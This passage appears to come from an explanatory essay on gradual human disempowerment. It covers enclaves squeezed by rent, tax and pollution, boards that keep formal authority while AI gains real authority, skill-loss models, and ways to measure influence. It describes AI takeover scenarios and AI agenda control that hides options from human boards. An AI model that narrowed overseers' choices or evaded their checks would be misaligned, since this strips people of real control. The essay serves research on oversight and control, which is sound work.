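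Taxes could also force owners out. Duvenaud points out that people already defend property taxes partly because the taxes push older owners out of oversized houses and make room for families. Suppose land sells for 20 times its yearly rent, and the government taxes 1 percent of its value each year. In the example, the tax starts at 2 percent of the community's income and reaches 100 percent after about 83 years. But the tax is always a fifth of the rent the land could earn, so the community could lease out a fifth of its land and pay the tax indefinitely. At a tax rate of 5 percent, the tax would equal the entire rent, and owning the land would be no safer than renting it.

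A separate human community's survival would depend on who sets the tax rate, and those people or AIs may live outside it. The government could also seize the community's land outright. Duvenaud suggests that institutions focused on growth might dismiss special protection for people as "speciesist", and that arguing for it could in effect become illegal, which would leave the community no lawful way to defend its position.

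### Food, medicine and clean air

An enclave with secure land would still need supplies from outside. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. Goods that take a lot of resources to produce would become more expensive, so people might struggle to buy food, and some necessities might eventually disappear from the market. Virtual entertainment could remain abundant because AI thinking would be cheap.

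A shrinking human share of the economy would not by itself make supplies harder to get. Companies sell to customers who can cover the cost of serving them, and eight billion well-off people would still be a huge market even if the machine economy were a thousand times larger. Supplies would become harder to get if the land and energy needed to produce them became too expensive, as in the rent example.

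People could also lose goods and services whose costs they had shared with the machine economy. A railway might cost 100 a year to run and earn 95 from freight and 5 from passengers. If the machine companies moved their freight another way, the passengers would have to pay twenty times as much or lose the line. Cheap automated production might solve some of these problems, since a small community could make its own medicines or spare parts if it had the materials.

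Pollution is harder for an enclave to escape. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which solar panels and other machine infrastructure become more profitable than farming in one region after another. Food supplies dwindle, and some places become more polluted with substances that are toxic to people but harmless to machines. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of farming's collapse, although nobody set out to kill humanity.

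Critch and Tsimerman use the scenario to show how such a disaster could happen and don't present it as inevitable. In it, people lose their political power before they lose the farmland. Robots have gained legal rights and outnumber human voters, so people can't pass a law to protect farms or clean air. An enclave with secure ownership would have the same problem if it couldn't influence what its neighbours released into the air.

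### A small cost to a vast economy

Wiblin objects that people would probably have secured some part of the Earth by then, and that even half the Earth's surface would be negligible compared with the land, energy and materials AI could find in space. Growiec and colleagues warn that human and AI economies on a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, but they make a similar exception for an AI economy that operated entirely in space. As long as there was no conflict, inequality among people might even fall again while the AI economy pulled ahead.

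An AI might have to give up extremely little to spare the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of the energy it collects. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't give that sum to everyone who would like it. An AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to gain from sparing the Earth would likewise have no reason to give up even this much energy.

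AI might leave people the little land and energy they need if it cared about them a little or relied on the same property law, but neither reason is certain to be strong enough. Lo and Zhao find that even when competition between AIs favors some concern for people, it may favor too little for people to survive. Property law also has a limit, since in Yudkowsky's example people could own all the land on Earth and still lose their sunlight to something built far away.

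Duvenaud answers Wiblin by asking who would be on the other side of the deal. He compares people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government that valued monkeys could protect the forest. Without one, the city would expand piece by piece, and eventually someone living beside the last trees would want that land because it could double the size of their plot, even though the forest might be a tiny fraction of the city's wealth.

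AI might make such a deal easier to enforce. Wiblin suggests that rival powers could jointly build an AI to uphold a division of resources, which each could inspect beforehand. Duvenaud agrees that the ability to coordinate will probably improve, but he expects human influence to decline over the same period, so people would have to secure the deal early. Mohseni also recommends securing it early.

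Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is AI that is truly on people's side, because it could warn them of such dangers and help them respond. But a government might not let citizens have AI that could organize effective protests against it. An enclave might then have excellent AI doctors and teachers but no AI that would help it fight a new land tax.

### Whether growth would continue without interruption

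Most of these dangers to an enclave require the machine economy to keep growing for decades after people have lost much of their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment take such uninterrupted progress for granted. Jedlička objects that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh both describe feedback that makes the situation worse but none that slows it down, and that people in these scenarios hardly fight back.

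Jedlička expects much more conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI could similarly divide societies into people whose living depends on its expansion and people who have lost their work or independence to it. The outcome might differ between the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws and institutions differ. Fear of advanced AI could even provoke what Jedlička calls a social singularity, a reaction strong enough to stop or redirect the technology's development before it arrived.

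This is a good reason not to treat the 49 years in the rent example as a forecast. A war, a revolt or a new land law could change the growth rates at any time. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely such interruptions are, and accepts that change could be gradual for a long time before unrest broke out. The early machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, and Jedlička notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order.

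The residents of a comfortable enclave might also react too late. In the rent example, they grow richer for 28 years, so many may see no need to protest until AI has replaced the workers and soldiers whose refusal could once have made a difference. Differences between countries might help an enclave more than protest would, because it needs only one government that is willing and able to protect it. That government would have to hold out against countries that gave their land to machines and grew faster as a result.

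Duvenaud also expects the decline to be interrupted. He thinks the most likely course is that people gradually lose influence until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or some other fast takeover follows. An interruption could therefore either save an enclave or destroy it.

### Protection that people can't change

Suppose the enclave survives because a treaty protects its land from rent, tax and pollution. Its residents would live well and have authority over much of their daily lives, including their own schools and courts. But if they had no part in setting the treaty's terms and couldn't change them, they would have no influence over the conditions that kept them alive.

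Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, with new tools for making art and stronger ties between tribes, but they remain marginal within modern states. A human enclave could flourish in the same way without having any effect on how the surrounding economy used its land and energy. (Indigenous people can also vote and go to court in those states, which the residents of an enclave might not be able to do.)

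Withdrawal doesn't have to mean disempowerment. In Wiblin's highlights from the interview, Duvenaud says it would be fine to live like the Amish or turn the Earth into a nature preserve, as long as people decided this for themselves and competition didn't force it on them. But a free decision might not be enough for later generations, because the people who agreed to the treaty would have chosen to give up most of their influence, and their grandchildren would inherit the result.

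A fixed treaty would also become less suitable over time. If the enclave's population grew by 1 percent a year, the land per person would halve in about 70 years. Its residents would then have to limit births, accept more crowding or ask for more land. An AI that enforced the original division perfectly would protect them from their neighbours but also refuse any request for more land. By the standard of Sienicki and Sienicki, the residents would keep meaningful influence only if they had a realistic way to reopen the agreement, such as a vote that could change the decisions of the body that divides up land and energy.

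## Organizations headed by people and run by AI

People could also stay at the centre of the AI economy by heading its organizations as directors, ministers and generals. An organization is human-run in this sense if people hold its top positions, but it can still leave almost every choice to AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 large companies, all with human boards. At first, human managers write the plans. Ten years later, the count of human-run companies is still 1,000, but AI drafts the options, forecasts their results and recommends one, which the boards approve.

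Sienicki and Sienicki warn that formal authority could persist after effective influence has disappeared, as the British monarch's has. The count would also leave out changes below the board, since a mixed firm can replace nearly all its human staff with AI while its board stays the same.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction between real authority and the formal right to decide comes from a 1997 model of a superior and a subordinate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. In the model, real authority goes to whoever has the information. Both people look for a good project. If the superior learns enough to compare the projects, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, provided that their interests are close enough, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. With E as the chance that the superior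 is informed and e as the chance that the subordinate is, the subordinate decides in practice with probability

(1 − E) × e.

An AI that studies every proposal thoroughly has an e close to 1. If a board has time to investigate one proposal in ten, E is 0.1, and the AI has real authority over about 90 percent of decisions even though the board signs all of them.

Two very different boards can reject their AIs' proposals equally often. In this invented example, each board receives 200 proposals a year.

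| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the board would oppose if it understood them | 20 | 2 |
| Share of proposals it investigates | 10% | 100% |
| Proposals it rejects | 2 | 2 |
| Proposals it approves but would have opposed | 18 | 0 |

Both boards approve 99 percent of proposals. Board A does so because it rarely knows what it is approving, and Board B because its AI nearly always proposes what the board wants. A board that never rejects anything may still have a great deal of influence if the AI has learned not to propose what the board would refuse.

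Rejections are more informative when someone knows which proposals should be rejected. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, suggests sending overseers cases they should flag to see whether they flag them. If an auditor slipped 20 deliberately flawed plans into each board's papers, Board A would catch about two and Board B would catch all 20.

Board B also needs information that doesn't come from the AI whose proposals it is judging. Otherwise it can check whether a plan is consistent with the forecasts, but not whether the forecasts are any good. The board also has to be able to refuse without doing the company serious harm. The right to switch the system off is of little use if a week without it would bankrupt the company. Regular trial shutdowns would show whether staff can run the company without AI, and whether they can restore an earlier policy after the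 AI has reorganized the company around a new one.

### Options that never reach the board

A board can investigate every proposal and still have little authority if an AI decides what to propose. Suppose the AI considers fifty ways to cut costs and presents three, all of which close a factory. The directors can choose among the three, but they never see the plan that would have kept all the factories open. RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* calls this AI agenda control and lists it among the ways people could lose influence.

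The company that built the AI may have narrowed the options before the board's staff used it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this case. The developer sets the AI's values in training, the organization chooses the prompts and workflow, and individual users ask the questions. Prompts can change the AI's recommendations only within the limits set in training.

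Park measures how far a recommendation has to move before the AI changes its mind. If it recommends its default option with probability p, the smallest shift that removes its preference for that option is

½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))).

The shift is 0.51 for an AI that picks its default 90 percent of the time, 1.61 at 99 percent and 2.76 at 99.9 percent. If training limits the shift to 1, for instance, a manager with good reasons might persuade the first AI but not the other two.

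Park tested this with 20 two-option business scenarios. After alignment training, in which developers teach a model values such as honesty and safety, Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so. In a separate stakeholder-ranking task, alignment training changed which groups the model favoured but did not make it neutral.

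Some of this rigidity is useful, because an AI that managers can talk into anything is dangerous. The scenarios also show only what AIs recommend, and real managers might ignore the advice. But if managers usually follow it, some of the board's real authority passes to the AI's developer. Thousands of companies would then lose some of their independence to a few AI developers, though humanity as a whole may lose nothing.

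### Deliberation as a cost

Boards might give up real authority because using it takes time. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in government while elections and budget votes continue. AI systems that select news to attract attention push visible crises to the top of the agenda. Officials have to respond quickly, and human discussion seems too slow compared with an AI that answers at once, so they skip it more often. The analysts who could have challenged the AI move to emergency work or leave, which makes the AI harder to challenge and delegating to it more attractive.

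Sahoo represents people's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations by C, which evolves from year to year as

C next year = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09U).

D is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI without deliberating, and U is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. If officials delegate every decision and their capacity goes unused, it falls by 17 percent a year and halves in under four years. If they delegate half their decisions but keep using their capacity for the rest, it falls by 4 percent a year and halves in about 17 years.

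In Sahoo's baseline simulation, capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years. With slower erosion this takes 40 to 50 years, and with faster erosion 8 to 12. The equation guarantees that any lasting delegation eventually drives capacity (C) towards zero, because both terms subtract and nothing can raise C. Sahoo nevertheless takes the fact that capacity runs out in every case as a sign that the result is robust. Modelling an organization that trained new analysts or held regular exercises would require a term that raises C, and capacity might then last indefinitely.

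The historical evidence doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't concern delegation to AI. Sahoo finds that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo also puts the 2007 figure at about 86 percent of federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent well over $2 trillion that year.

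The mechanism is still plausible, particularly for frequent decisions. A trading firm can't hold a meeting before each trade, but a three-week delay does little harm when a board is deciding on a power station meant to last forty years. People could therefore keep making the rare, large decisions without slowing the organization much. However, many small decisions can settle a large one in advance. If the AI has already chosen the suppliers, hired the engineers and signed the land options, the board's discussion may come too late to change the outcome.

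Sahoo proposes requiring some inefficiency, with protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on the most important choices. A formal right to contest AI decisions may not be enough. It could even make matters worse if the auditors reviewing complaints are AIs and hardly any complaint succeeds, because people would see what looks like a working appeals process and feel comfortable delegating more.

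Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, also describes checking AI output as a prisoner's dilemma. Each user saves time by accepting the output without verifying it, but when most users do this, the standards that everyone relies on decline. A firm that checks carefully pays for the checking alone, while its competitors save the money. Hila expects institutional rules to help because they commit everyone to the same standard.

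### Losing the skill to object

Time to deliberate is no use to a board if nobody in the company can recognize a bad plan any more. The engineers Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model how people lose a skill by delegating it. With H for human skill and D for the share of the work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1, skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

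The first part is learning, at speed α. People learn faster when they already know something and when they do more of the work themselves. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them start learning again after they have lost all their knowledge. The second part is forgetting, at speed β, which grows with delegation. If people delegate everything, they stop learning and continue to forget.

Delegation has its own equation:

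dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD].

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (an effect with strength γ) and when others around them delegate (an effect with strength δ). They never delegate less to stay in practice, which is the model's most pessimistic assumption.

In simulations with 100 people, average skill stays above 0.8 as long as K is below 0.8, but falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. A modest improvement in AI can therefore take people from competent to nearly helpless. Requiring people to do a fifth of the work without AI raises average skill at a K of 0.90 from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper presents this as preserving 92 percent more skill, but 0.305 is still low, and requiring 40 percent raises it only to 0.53. Unreliable AI also preserves skill by making people practise when it fails.

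The paper describes complete dependence as practically irreversible, but its learning equation implies that people would eventually regain their skill if they actually stopped using AI. Starting from no skill at all, they would need about three times as long to reach 0.9 as they would starting from 0.5. That could be far too slow for a company in trouble, and α may be small.

The forgetting rates come from studies of real people. Students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 percent lower than others on exams without it. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors detected precancerous growths at a 21 percent lower rate when they worked without the AI. Each rate is based on a single measured decline, so the equation was almost certain to fit. The paper acknowledges that the evidence supports the rates of decline but not the sudden collapse. Students whose AI gave hints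 instead of answers showed no decline, so how people use AI matters as well as how much they use it.

Directors might lose the ability to forecast sales but keep their sense of what the company should be for. A two-skill extension of the model allows for this, since people can put the time they save on one skill into the other. Their total skill rises slightly, but only until AI becomes good at the second skill too. The model doesn't distinguish between skills and preferences, though, and a board that can't design a better plan may still know that it doesn't want to close the factory.

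### What companies report so far

In April 2026 a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence*, workers in the AI applications the group examined spent more of their time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills these jobs required. This doesn't show whether workers are generally losing skill, because people can get worse at a job even if its requirements stay the same.

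Supervision could mean Board A or Board B. A position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, which EconoTimes also describes, gives reasons to worry about Board A. People who repeatedly have to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and long periods of automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise it.

Counting how often people step in wouldn't settle which board a company resembles. If AI writes a company's software, a person's contribution to a change could range from redesigning the program to correcting one instruction, and both would count as one intervention. People who took part in only 10 percent of changes, but chose which 10 percent, might have more authority than people who made small corrections to all of them.

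### Measuring influence

Most proposed indicators track how much AI does. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output, how far companies rely on it for their biggest decisions, how much culture it creates and how much legal and policy work it does. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers such figures on the economy, culture and society. These figures can show where people are becoming less necessary, perhaps early enough to respond, but not whether a company's directors are using AI to get what they want or no longer know what it is doing. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes the same objection and suggests combining adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI.

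Sahoo's indicators come closer to measuring authority. They include how often people challenge AI recommendations, how much longer people take to decide than AI does, and how long experts stay in jobs devoted to prevention. As with the two boards, a fall in challenges could mean that people have given up or that the AI has improved. Expert turnover is less ambiguous, because a ministry that has lost its last independent forecaster can't check the AI's forecasts, however good or bad they are.

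Testers can distinguish these cases by planting errors, but only for the kinds of error they think of. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that overseers can also fail for institutional reasons. They may spot a problem but keep quiet because they fear liability, or report it to someone who takes months to act. A test would therefore have to follow a flagged proposal until somebody stops it.

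RAND recommends "agency evaluations", which would measure whether an AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions (groups whose agreement settles an outcome) or shapes the alternatives those people see. At the extreme, one minimal coalition decides everything. These evaluations could detect power moving from a board of twelve to two executives and an AI, even if all twelve members kept voting.

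Researchers have also tried to define influence mathematically. One measure, called empowerment, is the amount of information that can pass from a person's actions to future states of the world. If four buttons reliably produce four different outcomes, the person has two bits of empowerment. If the AI produces the same outcome whichever button they press, they have none. A vote that changes nothing would also score zero. But four buttons that choose the colour of the company's logo provide two bits, and so do four buttons with important effects but no labels. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) similarly argues that empowerment ignores what people want and so can't show how much they have lost by their own standards. An alternative called POWER averages how well someone could do across many possible goals, but someone who would get good outcomes whatever they did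 scores highly without controlling anything.

### Whether delegating to aligned AI is a loss

All these measures treat a fall in human decision-making as at least a warning, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* Davidson argues that it could be good news. In Davidson's view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. Handing decisions to it could increase people's effective control, because more of what they want would happen. Refusing to do so could be a grave mistake, and Davidson compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Many problems of oversight might disappear if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests.

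Aghion and Tirole's model supports part of this. If a board deciding alone would make the choice it would want on reflection 70 percent of the time, and an AI would make that choice 95 percent of the time, the board gets more of what it wants by delegating. *Who's in Charge?* likewise distinguishes deference from disempowerment, since someone who follows a good doctor's advice has not lost control of their health.

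The argument is weaker on how people would know that the AI is still aligned. They could check this without making every decision themselves. Suppose the board delegates all 200 of its yearly decisions and has independent experts investigate ten of them, chosen at random. If the AI began making choices the board would oppose in a fifth of cases, the experts would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one within a year. The board could then change or replace the AI. The board would therefore keep real authority over the arrangement, even though it had given up real authority over individual decisions.

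That safeguard requires experts whose judgement doesn't come from the AI, and the skill-loss model suggests that they need regular practice. The safeguard also works much better against a general drift than against a single ruinous decision, which would probably be among the 190 that nobody investigated. Davidson's conclusion is therefore most persuasive for decisions that people can reverse. Davidson hopes that people will respond to problems as they emerge, with help from AI, but they can do so only if they notice the problems while they can still act.

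A problem is easy to notice when an AI does a single task, such as driving a car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can tell whether the car reached it. It is harder to notice in a ministry where one AI estimates next year's demand for hospital beds, another drafts the budget and a third ranks the proposals for the minister. Each AI does its assigned task, but their combined output may determine which hospitals close.
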